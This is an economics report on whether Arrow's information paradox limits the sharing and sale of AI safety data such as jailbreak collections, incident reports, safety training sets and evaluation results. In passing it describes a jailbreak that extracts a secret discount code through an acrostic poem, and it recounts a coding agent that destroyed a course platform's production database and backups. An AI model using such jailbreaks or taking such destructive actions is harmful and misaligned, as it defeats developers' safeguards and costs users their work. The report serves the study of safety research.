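# Arrow's information paradox and the supply of shared AI safety data

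## What safety data are, and why copying them costs almost nothing

AI safety data are data that people use to find, measure or reduce harmful behaviour by AI systems. They include prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards, reports of things that went wrong, examples for training a model to behave better, test questions, and the scores that models get on those questions. Producing them takes skilled labour and often a lot of computing, but copying them takes only a download. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that markets tend to produce too little information and to make too little use of what they produce. How far that argument applies to safety data depends on what sort of economic good they are, which varies from one type of safety data to another.

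This report uses "data" in the sense given by Jones and Tonetti (2019) in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data*. They define information as all economic goods that a string of ones and zeros can represent completely. Information that consists of instructions for making a good, such as a blueprint or a computer program, is an idea, and all other information is data. A million labelled photographs are data, while an image-recognition program trained on them is an idea. Similarly, a technique for writing jailbreaks is an idea, and the thousand prompts it yields, with a note of which ones worked, are data. The distinction is less clear for prompts than for photographs, because a prompt is itself an instruction to a machine. But people who collect such prompts mostly want them as raw material for training and testing, and in that use they are data.

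### Five kinds of safety data

A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a developer has trained a shop's chatbot never to reveal a discount code, and a customer gets the code by asking for a poem whose lines begin with the code's letters. A record of that exchange is a piece of safety data. *SoK* (2025) introduced JailbreakDB, a collection of prompts in which each entry has five fields: the standing instructions to the model, the user's prompt, a label for whether the prompt is a jailbreak attempt, its source and its tactic. It holds 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets.

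Academics, hired testers and hobbyists all produce such records. For *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students in Rome each spent a two-hour session attacking models. Together they produced 1,364 conversations, at about four minutes of student time per conversation, not counting the time needed to label the attack techniques. This labour is part of the first-copy cost, the cost of producing the data once. Downloading another copy of the whole set takes a few seconds.

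Failure reports come from a different group of people. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) separates a flaw, meaning conditions or behaviours that would allow a system to violate a safety or security policy, from an incident, a real event that has already led to harm, loss or a violation. The AI Incident Database's *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026) describes a fairly benign incident. An engineer let a coding agent manage the cloud servers behind an online course platform. The agent swapped in an old file listing what infrastructure existed, then ran a command that destroyed everything on the list, including two and a half years of students' work and the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff restored the data about 24 hours later. The engineer published an hour-by-hour timeline and a list of safeguards that would have prevented the deletion, and anyone who runs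 a similar agent can read the post and adopt them.

The first-copy cost of an incident report is the cost of noticing, writing up, checking and classifying the incident. It excludes the cost of the accident itself, which would have been the same had nobody reported it. The AI Incident Database, a free public collection, has done this work for eight years. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) puts the total at over 5,000 reports that staff and volunteers collected, annotated by hand and maintained. The work continues, and *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 new incidents between May and July 2026 alone. McGregor also reports that in one month users transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. The following month, traffic exceeded the servers' free capacity and the hosting bill jumped. Each copy costs almost nothing, but the total for that many copies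 can be large enough to need funding.

Many failure reports go to the developer or a government and never reach a public database. The EU AI Act sets deadlines of two to fifteen days for reporting serious incidents, and California's SB 53 sends reports of "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Public databases hold only what the press has covered or someone has volunteered (*Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, 2025), and outsiders cannot analyse reports that stay inside a company.

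A safety training set is used to teach a model which answers to prefer. A typical item might contain the question "How many of these vitamin tablets can I take at once?", two answers, and an annotator's judgement about which is safer. If one answer guesses a number and the other recommends checking the label and asking a pharmacist, the annotator would choose the second. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) contains 166,800 preference items, along with 265,000 question-and-answer pairs whose safety labels cover 19 categories of harm. People make most of these judgements, often through labelling firms. For *SafeSora* (2024), a preference dataset for video generators, a contractor in Beijing supplied 28 full-time workers at roughly $8 to $9 an hour. *PKU-SafeRLHF* and much other academic work of this type are open to anyone, but commercial developers can keep their own sets in-house.

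*LLM360 K2* (2025), which documents the building of a large open model, illustrates the difference between producing safety data and copying them. An expert team and the 54 outsourced annotators it guided wrote 50,000 attack prompts for safety training, with help from language models. The developers also drew on existing open datasets, four of which contain 202,479 prompts between them. They had to pay people to write the new prompts, but could reuse the existing ones after checking the licence.

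An evaluation set is a fixed collection of test items for scoring models on some behaviour. One item might have a user ask whether to stop a prescribed medicine on a friend's advice, with a rule that the reply fails if it agrees without mentioning a doctor. Universities, companies and industry bodies write these sets, and the labour can cost more than for training data because the items must be right. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) employed 50 student annotators in seven Southeast Asian languages at $18 an hour, after a paid trial that some of them failed. In a contest for the GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark*, 320 participants submitted more than 42,000 attacks, which yielded 4,216 verified items. The first-copy cost of each verified item therefore includes the effort spent on about nine discarded ones.

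Evaluation results are the scores that AI systems receive on safety tests. MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots on its AILuminate safety benchmark by comparing each system with a reference model. A system graded "Good" gives between half and one and a half times as many violating responses as the reference, and one graded "Poor" gives more than three times as many. A journalist or a buyer choosing a chatbot can use the published grades without running any tests. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also uses them, noting that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use and that every model tested did worse under jailbreak attempts.

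Here, the cost of the first copy is mostly computing. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that it cost about $40,000 to run nine models through nine benchmarks once each for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of AI agents. Those benchmarks mainly measure capability, but safety tests that run an agent through long tasks have the same cost structure. Short question-and-answer tests are far cheaper. In *Every Eval Ever* (2026), Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues collected published results for 22,235 models on 2,273 benchmarks in one free database, and they estimate that rerunning all the tests would cost between $4,000 and $370,000. They consider the lower figure unrealistic, and even the upper one assumes 1,000 short questions per benchmark and excludes the extra cost of agent tests, repeated runs and human labelling.

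### Non-rival, but easy to lock up

Economists sort goods by two properties that people often confuse. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others. Jones and Tonetti's examples are a kilogram of rice and an hour of an accountant's time. Data are non-rival because any number of people can train on the same labelled images at once. A good is excludable if its holder can keep others from using it. The two properties are independent, so there are four combinations. The general examples below come from Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*.

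| | Excludable | Non-excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an oil reserve; an annotator's working hour | Common good: ocean fish stocks; free capacity on a public database's servers |
| **Non-rival** | Club good: an academic journal; a test set that only members may use | Public good: a stable climate; a jailbreak collection that anyone can download |

Copying safety data costs almost nothing, which makes them non-rival but not necessarily a public good, because a public good must also be non-excludable. Jones and Tonetti argue that data are, if anything, easier to guard than ideas. Engineers take ideas with them when they change jobs, but they cannot memorize a large dataset, and its owner can encrypt it and monitor who opens it. In their example of self-driving cars, everyone knows about machine learning, while each company keeps its own driving records private.

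A safety dataset becomes a public good when its holder releases it, which has little to do with its content. For each language in its AILuminate benchmark, MLCommons has over 24,000 test prompts. It publishes 12,000 for practice and keeps 12,000 secret for the official test, because a test stops being useful once developers have trained models on its items. Both sets contain the same kind of data and cover the same hazards, but only the published set is a public good. Release is hard to reverse because every recipient can make further copies.

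A tester can even use safety data on someone else's system while keeping them secret. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a "double-blind" evaluation in which an outside tester runs prompts on a Gemini model inside a secure computing environment. The environment hides the prompts from Google and the model's weights from the tester.

A club good is one that members can share without leaving less for each other, and that outsiders can be kept from using. Sharing data this way is a middle ground between secrecy and public release, and the AI Incident Database has begun to use it. Its records are free to everyone, but McGregor offers sponsoring companies "early and guaranteed access" to incident data, so sponsors are partly paying for a head start.

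Appropriability is the share of a good's total value that its producer can capture. Suppose a laboratory spends $50,000 on a training set that is worth $20,000 to itself and $20,000 to each of nine other laboratories. If it gives the set away, it captures $20,000 out of $200,000, or 10 per cent. If it can exclude the others and sell each of them access for $15,000, it captures $155,000, or about 78 per cent. Excludability makes the higher figure possible, but the laboratory still has to find buyers and persuade them that the set is worth the price.

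### Safety data and safety

People outside the ten laboratories in that example also gain. If the training set makes a chatbot refuse to help with fraud, the people who would have been defrauded are better off, even if they have never heard of the chatbot. No laboratory can charge them for that benefit. Blomquist and colleagues treat safety in this sense as a global public good and distinguish it from the tools and knowledge that help to produce it, which may well be excludable.

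A company can make its product safer for the public by training on data that it never shares. A released dataset, however, protects nobody until someone uses it, and that use may be harmful. *PKU-SafeRLHF* warns that the same labels that teach a model to avoid harm could train one to cause it. The fact that safety is a public good therefore does not by itself make safety data a public good, nor can we assume that each release adds to safety in proportion to its size. In Jones and Tonetti's terms, data are a factor of production, and what they produce depends on who has them.

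### Production, sharing and duplication

Complaints about the supply of safety data tend to conflate three questions: whether people produce enough data, whether holders share the data that exist, and whether different groups pay to produce the same data. The answers affect one another, since more sharing reduces the incentive to duplicate data and may also reduce the incentive to produce them, but evidence about one question does not settle the others.

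For near misses, or accidents that almost happened, the problem is producing the data. Sidhu and colleagues observe that mature high-risk fields routinely collect reports of near misses, and that AI has no widely adopted system for doing so. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident mostly covers harm that has already occurred. If nobody records a near miss, there are no data to withhold or copy, so a policy on openness won't help.

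Some jailbreaks work on many companies' models at once. Longpre and colleagues found that the organisations that receive reports of such flaws do not pass them on by default, so the finder has to notify each developer separately, through forms that require different information. Somebody has already paid the first-copy cost of these data, yet people who could use them at almost no further cost go without. Jones and Tonetti offer one explanation, which is that firms may hoard data for fear of helping a competitor displace them.

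Duplicated work is easiest to see in evaluations. Hugging Face describes a frontier laboratory, an academic group, an auditor and a journalist each paying to run overlapping models on overlapping benchmarks, because the only record of the earlier runs is a single accuracy figure in a document. An independent reproduction of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $46,000, slightly more than the original.

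Some of that repeated work is useful, though. One language model, LLaMA 65B, scored 63.7 on a standard knowledge test when one group ran it and 48.8 when another did, because of differences in the testing software. Copying the first score would not have revealed this. A second run is wasteful only if the people who paid for it would have been satisfied with the first group's data, had they been able to get them.

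## Arrow's argument about information as a commodity

In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) asked whether perfect competition would lead to the right amount of effort going into invention, which he defined broadly as the production of knowledge. Economists already knew of three conditions under which competition can misallocate resources. A good may be indivisible, so that people need the whole of it or none. For example, a bakery needs one copy of a recipe whether it bakes ten loaves or ten thousand. The producer may be unable to charge everyone who benefits. The producer may also have to pay for the work while its result is still uncertain. Arrow argued that all three conditions hold for information.

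Arrow's argument starts from the premise that people are uncertain which of several states of the world they are in. An observation that would change their estimates therefore has economic value, because whoever has it can make more profitable decisions. Some observations come from research, and others are by-products of ordinary business, as when a shopkeeper learns what local customers want. Safety data can have this kind of value even when nobody would call them inventions. A developer that learns that its chatbot reveals customers' addresses in answer to a certain kind of question will think the product less likely to be ready to sell, and may avoid a lawsuit by delaying the release a month.

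### Three separate claims

The chapter makes three claims about selling such information, on price, copying and the buyer's ignorance, and only the third is the information paradox.

Passing information on often costs very little. Arrow reasoned that if it cost nothing, the efficient arrangement would be to give it to everyone free, and any positive price would turn away people who could have used it. Suppose a laboratory can share an evaluation set at no cost but charges $15,000 for access, and two university groups would each get $3,000 worth of use from it. Neither group buys access, so $6,000 of benefit is lost without saving the laboratory any money.

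Without legal protection, the owner of information has a monopoly only until the first sale, because the buyer can then reproduce it at little or no cost. If the first buyer pays $15,000 and offers copies at $5,000, the next buyer can offer them at $1,000, and the price falls towards the cost of a download. The owner can avoid this by keeping the information and using it alone, but Arrow considered that wasteful for society and often disappointing for the owner, since others may be able to make better use of it.

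Sellers of AI training tasks have found ways to cope with this problem. Barber and Denain, writing for the research group Epoch AI, interviewed 18 people about the trade in reinforcement learning environments, the simulated workplaces in which laboratories train models by trial and error. Two founders of companies that build these environments independently estimated that an exclusive sale costs four to five times as much as a non-exclusive one, so a seller who gives up exclusivity needs about five customers to earn as much. Most of the tasks in these environments teach capabilities rather than safety, and the customers are a few large laboratories, which have little reason to pass their purchases on to competitors. The premium is what buyers pay to keep the tasks from rivals. They would pay it even if they had examined every task beforehand, so it is unrelated to the information paradox.

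Arrow wrote that the value of information "for the purchaser is not known until he has the information", and that by then he has in effect acquired it for nothing. A buyer cannot give back a secret after reading it, as he could a used car after a test drive. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) proposes that AI agents read the information on buyers' behalf and forget whatever the buyers do not purchase.

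Each claim can be true when the others are false. A positive price excludes low-value users even if everyone knows what the data are worth and nobody can copy them. Copying undermines the seller even if buyers are perfectly informed. The paradox arises even if only one buyer has any use for the information, as with a flaw in a chatbot that a company built for its own staff. The company has no one to resell to and there are no low-value users to exclude, but it cannot tell what the information is worth until someone describes the flaw.

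Later writers often merge the three. *Raziel* (2018), a proposal for private contracts on blockchains, quotes Arrow's paradox but attributes it to the producer's loss of monopoly, which is the copying problem. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) states the paradox and immediately adds that non-rivalry, non-excludability and uncertain value together make efficient pricing impossible. Merging them suggests that anything easy to copy is also impossible to value in advance, which is often false for safety data. A survey, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), distinguishes the need for access to data in order to value them from the producer's worry about resale after selling one copy. Arrow drew a similar distinction seven years after the original chapter, in *The Organization of Economic Activity*, where he listed the inability to exclude and the lack of information needed to conclude a deal as two different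 causes of market failure.

### Paying the average

Arrow suggested that buyers who cannot inspect information before buying it might go by experience and pay the average past value of information of that class. He pointed out that this is inefficient whenever an item is worth different amounts to different people. For example, the developer of a text-only chatbot might pay the going rate for a jailbreak that works only through images, while another developer who badly needs it doesn't buy it because the rate seems too high for an average jailbreak.

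Average pricing can also change what sellers offer. Suppose thirty researchers have each found one jailbreak, and only one developer is buying. Ten of the jailbreaks are worth $9,000 each to the developer, ten are worth $5,000 each, and ten are slight variations on known attacks, worth $1,000 each. The researchers know which kind they have. They could also use it in other ways, such as publishing it for credit, so they will not sell the best kind for less than $6,000, the middle kind for less than $3,500, or the worst for less than $500. The developer cannot tell the kinds apart without seeing them.

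| Round | Jailbreaks on offer | Average value, which the developer pays | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All thirty | $5,000 | Holders of the best, who want $6,000 |
| 2 | Twenty | $3,000 | Holders of the middling ones, who want $3,500 |
| 3 | Ten | $1,000 | Nobody |

If the developer could tell the jailbreaks apart, all thirty would be sold. The gain from each sale is the difference between what the jailbreak is worth to the developer and the least the researcher would accept, and the total would be $50,000. With average pricing, only the ten worst jailbreaks are sold, and the total gain is $5,000.

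Arrow said only that buying on the basis of average value is inefficient. The argument that it also drives out good sellers comes from Akerlof's (1970) study of used cars, *The Market for "Lemons"*. In Akerlof's model, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2, and each car is worth its quality to its owner and one and a half times that to a buyer. At a price p of 2 or less, only owners whose cars are worth less than p will sell. The average car on offer then has quality p/2 and is worth three-quarters of p to a buyer, so no buyer will pay p. At a price above 2, every owner will sell, but the average car is worth only 1.5 to a buyer. Therefore no car sells at any price, even though every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) applies this argument to Arrow's paradox. Sellers who hide their information get the average price, so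 those with the most valuable information leave, and the average falls until only worthless information is on sale.

The market does not have to collapse. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (2026), which studies how consumers choose AI products, gives the uninformed buyer's willingness to pay as (1 − λ)u_H + λu_L, where λ is the share of bad products and u_H and u_L are the values of a good and a bad one. If only the best and worst jailbreaks existed, the developer would pay (1 − λ) × $9,000 + λ × $1,000. If no more than 37.5 per cent of the jailbreaks were bad, this would be at least the $6,000 that the best researchers want. A market with average pricing can therefore survive when most items are good, although the best sellers get less than their items are worth.

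### Property rights and leaks

Arrow accepted that the paradox would disappear if the seller could keep secure property rights in the use of the information, because a buyer could look first and would still have to pay before using it. He doubted that the law could ever fully secure these rights, because using information productively reveals at least part of it, employees move between firms, and nobody can draw a sharp line around one item of information. His example was a metal found in tests to resist heat. An inventor who hears about it and then tests chemically related metals has used the discovery, and in principle ought to pay something towards it.

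Jailbreaks raise the same difficulty. If a developer sees a jailbreak, declines to buy it and then trains a filter on a thousand variations of it, the developer has used it, but the researcher would have trouble proving this. Secure property rights would also not help the university groups that can't afford a price of $15,000. Such rights might make matters worse, since an owner with legal protection can keep the price up. Arrow accepted that rewarding inventors through property rights means that people use their inventions too little, which is partly why he wanted governments and other non-profit bodies to finance research.

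His other qualification is that leaks are an advantage once the information exists. If passing it on costs nothing, it is best distributed free, and whatever stops the owner from charging brings it to more people. This assumes that the extra users do no harm, which is doubtful for a working jailbreak, and that passing information on is free. In the later paper, Arrow stressed that even when the physical cost is low, somebody has to put the information into a form that others can understand, and recipients can absorb only so much. A safety team that receives 40,000 unlabelled prompts for free may need weeks to find out what they contain.

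### A different paradox, about prices

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) describes another paradox about information. It concerns investors who pay to research an asset and then trade in it, without selling their research to anyone. When they learn that the asset will do well, they buy it, which raises its price, and other investors can infer the good news from the price without paying for research. If the price revealed everything, research would bring no advantage and nobody would pay for it. But if nobody paid for it, the price would reveal nothing, and an investor could gain by doing research. A market with perfectly revealing prices therefore has no stable state. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, the market can be stable because prices also move for unrelated reasons. This noise hides part of what the informed investors know and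 leaves them a return on their research.

Arrow's paradox concerns an owner who loses by showing information to a possible buyer, but an owner can also lose by acting on it. For example, a bank might spend heavily on testing chatbots for safety and then sign a contract with one supplier. Other banks notice and choose the same supplier. They benefit from the tests without paying, but they never have to value test data they have not seen, as Arrow's buyer does.

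### Which safety data face the paradox

Arrow's paradox is stronger the more of the information's value a buyer gets by inspecting it. If the information is worth V and the buyer gets a share s of that value by looking at it, they will then pay at most (1 − s)V for the rest. The share is 1 for a password but close to zero for an encyclopedia, since a reader can judge an encyclopedia's quality from a few pages and still need the other volumes.

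For a single jailbreak, s is close to 1, because the jailbreak is a short text and a developer that has read it can start to block it and similar prompts. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one example of each of several kinds of attack, had a language model write many similar prompts, and used these to adapt their defences. The best defence cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kinds more than 240-fold, and that of altered versions more than 15-fold. A buyer who has seen one example therefore has little reason to pay for others like it.

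It is hard for a researcher to prove that a jailbreak works without revealing it. *The Legitimate Vulnerability Market* (Miller, 2007) describes the same problem with software flaws, the nearest older equivalent. If the seller attacks their own computer, the buyer cannot be sure that the seller has not tampered with it. If the seller attacks the buyer's computer, the buyer may record the attack. The problem is worse with chatbots, because most of them run on the developer's servers and the prompt has to reach those servers to work, so demonstrating a jailbreak on the buyer's system reveals it to the buyer. Even a vague description can reveal too much. In Miller's example, a seller names the program, mentions that the attack needs no login and says what type of error it exploits. A competent buyer can then find the flaw by searching a small amount of code.

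People still sell such information. Miller found a flaw in a common Linux program in 2005 and, after a long legal delay, asked a government organisation for $80,000. It agreed on the condition that the attack worked on a particular version of Linux, so he handed over the attack for its staff to test. More than two weeks later they were still testing it, and Miller, unpaid and nervous, settled for $50,000 regardless of the result. He thinks the sale happened only because his personal contacts put him in touch with the right people and gave the buyer some trust that the flaw was real and that he would not resell it. Schneier, in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, later reported that the market had matured substantially. The paradox therefore does not rule out a trade in jailbreaks, but it makes each sale depend on trust, which leaves a student with one good prompt and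 no contacts in a weak position.

Incident reports can have the same problem, because a headline may carry most of a report's value. For example, when engineers read that a coding agent deleted an online course platform's live database and its automatic backups, they know enough to move their own backups out of their agents' reach. They could learn more from the hour-by-hour timeline, but the headline already gives them the most important precaution, and a seller who withholds it has nothing to advertise. This problem applies to reports sold one at a time. Newspapers, which Arrow mentions as an established trade in information, avoid it by selling subscriptions. Readers do not know what tomorrow's issue will contain, but they know what past issues were worth to them. A publisher could sell a feed of incident reports the same way. A large database also contains counts and trends that no single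 headline reveals.

A buyer can judge a large training set from a sample. If a developer reads 500 random items from a set the size of PKU-SafeRLHF, which has 166,800 preference items, the seller has given away only 0.3 per cent of the data. If 50 of the 500 have wrong labels, the error rate in the whole set is very probably between 7 and 13 per cent. Kong and Valiant (2018), in *Estimating Learnability in the Sublinear Data Regime*, proved a stronger result for simple linear models. Learning to predict an outcome from d measurements takes a number of examples proportional to d, but in the simplest setting, a number proportional to √d is enough to estimate how good the predictions could become. With 10,000 measurements, this means something like a hundred examples instead of ten thousand. They suggest that a seller could hand over a sample that is too small to be useful but still shows the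 buyer whether the rest is worth buying. The theorem does not cover language models, but a marketplace can also test a dataset directly. In *Try Before You Buy* (2020), the marketplace runs the buyer's algorithm on each candidate dataset in a closed environment and reports the exact accuracy, without letting the buyer see or copy the data.

Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, are less optimistic. They describe a "verification paradox" that they consider particularly acute for data, because a buyer who can examine data can copy them perfectly. This is a good objection to letting a buyer examine the whole dataset, but offering a random sample largely avoids the problem. Their point about legal status is stronger, because a buyer cannot tell from the data whether the seller had the right to sell them. Their catalogue of 78 deals for AI training data shows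 that buyers and sellers do reach agreements, and the largest deals mostly use non-exclusive licences.

Sampling works badly when a few unusual items hold most of the value. Suppose a collection of 10,000 jailbreaks contains 20 that are new to the buyer. A random sample of 200 will miss all 20 about two times in three, and a sample that includes some of them reveals those before the buyer pays. A seller can therefore sell a jailbreak collection like a training set when the buyer wants variety, but faces the same problem as with a single jailbreak when the buyer wants only the few new ones.

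A buyer can judge an evaluation set by the scores it produces. A developer could submit two versions of its own model, one with safety training and one without. If the one without doesn't score much worse, the set is probably measuring something other than safety. The developer can run this check without seeing the items if the test setting hides the prompts, as the double-blind one that Google DeepMind described does. The owner can then keep selling scores without handing over the items.

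The paradox affects evaluation results least, because the buyer knows the question before learning the answer. *Is Selling Complete Information (Approximately) Optimal?* (2022) treats buying data as buying an experiment, whose value depends on what the buyer already believes. For example, a clinic might think there is a 10 per cent chance that a chatbot is unsafe. Using the chatbot would gain the clinic $100,000 if it is safe and cost $400,000 if it is not. Without a test, the clinic would use it, with an expected gain of 0.9 × $100,000 − 0.1 × $400,000 = $50,000. With a fully reliable test, the clinic would use it only if it passed, with an expected gain of 0.9 × $100,000 = $90,000. The test is therefore worth $40,000 to the clinic. The clinic can calculate this before seeing the result, so it can agree a price in advance if it trusts the tester. Once it has paid, however, it can easily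 share the result with every other clinic.

Sellers of training sets, evaluation sets and results therefore worry mainly about copying after the sale. The paradox is serious for single jailbreaks, single incidents, and collections whose value lies in a few new items. Even for these, much depends on the terms of sale. A researcher who finds a new jailbreak every month could sell a developer a year's supply at a price based on last year's finds, without showing any of them before the developer pays. But this requires a track record, which someone selling a first discovery does not have.

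## Proving that information is valuable without handing it over

A seller with no track record can still get paid. Arrow's solution to the paradox was secure property rights, but Burstein (2012), in *Exchanging Information Without Intellectual Property*, argues that a robust market in information does not need them. He argues that property rights, like the alternatives, suit only some circumstances. Some of the alternatives give the buyer a reason to pay after seeing the information, and others let the buyer judge it without being able to keep it.

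### Payment for silence

The seller can hand the information over first. *Markets for Partially Contractible Knowledge* (Anton and Yao, 2005) summarises Anton and Yao's 1994 model, in which an inventor faces two competing firms. Only the inventor knows whether the invention is good or worthless, and any demonstration would give it away. The inventor shows it to one firm for free. That firm now knows what the invention is worth and could use it without paying, but the inventor can still take it to the rival.

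Suppose each of two rival firms would earn $100,000 from the invention if it alone had it, and $30,000 if both had it. If the first firm pays nothing, the inventor can deal with the second, which would gain $30,000. The second firm, unlike the first, has not seen the invention, but it can protect itself by tying the payment to its later profits. The first firm would then earn $30,000 instead of $100,000, so it does better to pay the inventor about $30,000 not to deal with its rival. Anton and Yao call this the blackmail model. The threat is credible because the inventor and the second firm both gain from a deal whenever the first firm has offered much less than $30,000. It also works for an inventor with almost no money.

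A seller's threat to give the data to a rival is only as strong as the loss this would cause the buyer. If a safety training set would earn a developer $100,000 when no competitor has it and $95,000 when one does, the developer will pay at most $5,000 to keep it from the competitor. A jailbreak that works on both companies' models raises a worse problem, because the researcher is paid to withhold it from the second company, which leaves that company's model open to attack.

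### Showing part and betting on the rest

*The Sale of Ideas* (Anton and Yao, 2002) models a seller who reveals part of the information and sells the rest. Two firms are trying to develop the same product. Each has a probability p of succeeding unaided, and the seller's full know-how would raise this to q. A firm earns M if it alone succeeds and nothing otherwise, because competition eliminates the profit when both succeed. The seller publishes some of the know-how, and the firms bid for exclusive access to the rest by offering contracts. Under the winning contract, the buyer pays the seller if the buyer earns M, and the seller pays the buyer if it does not. The seller's payment cannot exceed the seller's wealth, L, which serves as a bond.

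If p = 0.4, q = 0.8, M = $10 million and L = $1 million, the seller in equilibrium publishes enough to raise both firms' chances to 0.7. The winning contract pays the seller about $7.33 million if the winner succeeds alone and costs the seller $1 million otherwise. The rest of the know-how raises the winner's chance to 0.8, while its rival still fails with probability 0.3. The winner therefore succeeds alone with probability 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, and the seller expects to gain $1 million.

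The bond is there to deter bluffing. A seller whose know-how reaches only 0.7 could publish all of it and pretend to have more. The winner's chance of succeeding alone would then be 0.21. With the bond, the bluffer would expect $750,000, the same as from being honest. Without a penalty for failure, a contract worth $1 million to the better seller would have to pay about $4.17 million on success. The bluffer would expect $875,000 from that contract, $125,000 more than from being honest.

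The seller's share of the value the know-how could add is L/(pM), which in this example is a quarter of $4 million. A $2 million bond would raise the share to half. A seller with no bond has to reveal all of the know-how and gets none of the value.

Sellers who also own something legally protected can do better. Anton and Yao (2005) show that such a seller should sell the protected part first and use the proceeds as a bond when selling the rest. The first buyer then has a head start, which weakens competition in the second sale, but the larger bond more than makes up for this. For example, a testing company could license its copyrighted software to a developer, then use the fee as a bond when selling its attack records.

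None of this helps a student with a single jailbreak, who has no bond to post and cannot usefully divide a short text. Someone with a large collection could publish part of it, but the contracts also need an outcome that a court can check. A court can find the profits from a new product in a firm's accounts, but those accounts don't record the attacks that a better filter prevented.

### A price list in advance

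In a bug bounty, a company promises a stated sum to anyone who reports a given kind of flaw. The company decides beforehand what that kind of flaw is worth and makes payment depend on the result of a test, so nobody has to bargain over a secret. Miller had no such price list to rely on when selling the Linux flaw.

OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced in July that the reward for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a fixed biosafety challenge, would rise from $25,000 to $50,000. OpenAI also turned the GPT-5.5 contest into an ongoing private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later frontier models. Under the original terms, set out in *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all five questions in the challenge, and could make smaller awards for partial success. It vetted the entrants, and a non-disclosure agreement covered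 all prompts, outputs, findings and communications. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) had offered the same $25,000 for a prompt that cleared ten questions, and $10,000 to the first team to clear them using several prompts.

OpenAI also runs a general safety bounty, which covers problems such as harmful actions by its agents and leaks of proprietary information, but not jailbreaks.

Anthropic at first offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks that exposed vulnerabilities in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. In a 2025 round, it offered up to $25,000 for verified universal jailbreaks of an unreleased system. More recently, it opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, where researchers can submit cyber jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model for review. Anthropic pointed out that developers and governments have no agreed framework for describing a jailbreak's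 severity. This makes it hard to set prices for much beyond a few predefined challenges.

The researcher still has to reveal the flaw before getting any money. Under its general security bounty, Anthropic pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. The researcher relies on the company wanting more reports in future, which is a fairly good safeguard when the test for success is clear. It is weaker for partial successes, where OpenAI decides whether to pay and the non-disclosure agreement makes it hard for a disappointed entrant to support a complaint with evidence.

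Paying only the first success also discourages entry. If ten equally able teams are certain to succeed eventually, a single $25,000 prize is worth an average of $2,500 to each. The nine teams that succeed later may each find a different jailbreak that the developer would like to know about, but the April terms guaranteed them no payment for a full success.

### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

Lawyers would suggest a confidentiality agreement, but to enforce one, the seller has to discover the misuse, gather evidence and go to court. The buyer may also refuse to sign. Anton and Yao (2008), in *Attracting skeptical buyers*, observe that sellers often waive confidentiality rights and explain this as a way to get doubtful buyers to take part.

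*NDAI* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing misuse instead of punishing it. In its model, an invention is worth *V* with a buyer's help, but the seller can realise only a fraction *a* of that alone. The buyer can take whatever the seller reveals without paying. Revealing a dollar's worth of information therefore costs the seller *a* dollars and brings in nothing, so the seller reveals nothing and ends up with *aV*, while the buyer gets nothing.

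The proposed remedy uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a computer that hides its programs and data even from the computer's owner. It can also give outsiders cryptographic proof of which program is running. The buyer and the seller each send a software agent into this environment. The buyer gives its agent a budget, the seller's agent reveals the invention, and the two agents bargain. If both accept a price, the hardware releases the invention to the buyer and the money to the seller. Otherwise, the hardware deletes everything.

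With perfect hardware and agents, the only equilibrium is full disclosure at a price of (1 + a)V/2, where V is the invention's value and a is the fraction of it the inventor could realise alone. The inventor gets what they would have earned without a deal, plus half the gain from the deal. If V is $50,000 and a is one fifth, the inventor would earn $10,000 without a deal. The deal adds $40,000, so the price is $30,000 and the buyer gains $20,000.

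Stephenson and colleagues considered using cryptographic proofs instead. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a seller could prove that an invention lifts 10,000 pounds on very little fuel. But the buyer might not think to ask about every property that matters. They might expect a forklift and receive an elephant, without having asked how much water it drinks. Even a proof of the right property can reveal too much. During the Second World War, they argue, news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes avoid dead ends. Similarly, a developer shown proof that some prompt defeats all five questions in a biosafety challenge would learn that its safeguards have failed, and its own staff could start looking for the weakness.

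### When the hardware leaks or the agents make mistakes

Stephenson and colleagues suggest protecting valuable secrets by splitting them among several hardware providers, so that a thief needs the cooperation of a minimum number of them. They estimate how valuable a secret could be before collusion became profitable for the providers. In their example, any three of five providers could reconstruct the secret, and a three-way conspiracy has only a 4.4 per cent chance of being detected. They assume that a provider caught cheating would lose its whole confidential-computing business, worth $7.5 billion. Collusion is then unprofitable for secrets worth up to about $1 billion. For anything more valuable, the seller reveals only as much as the hardware can protect.

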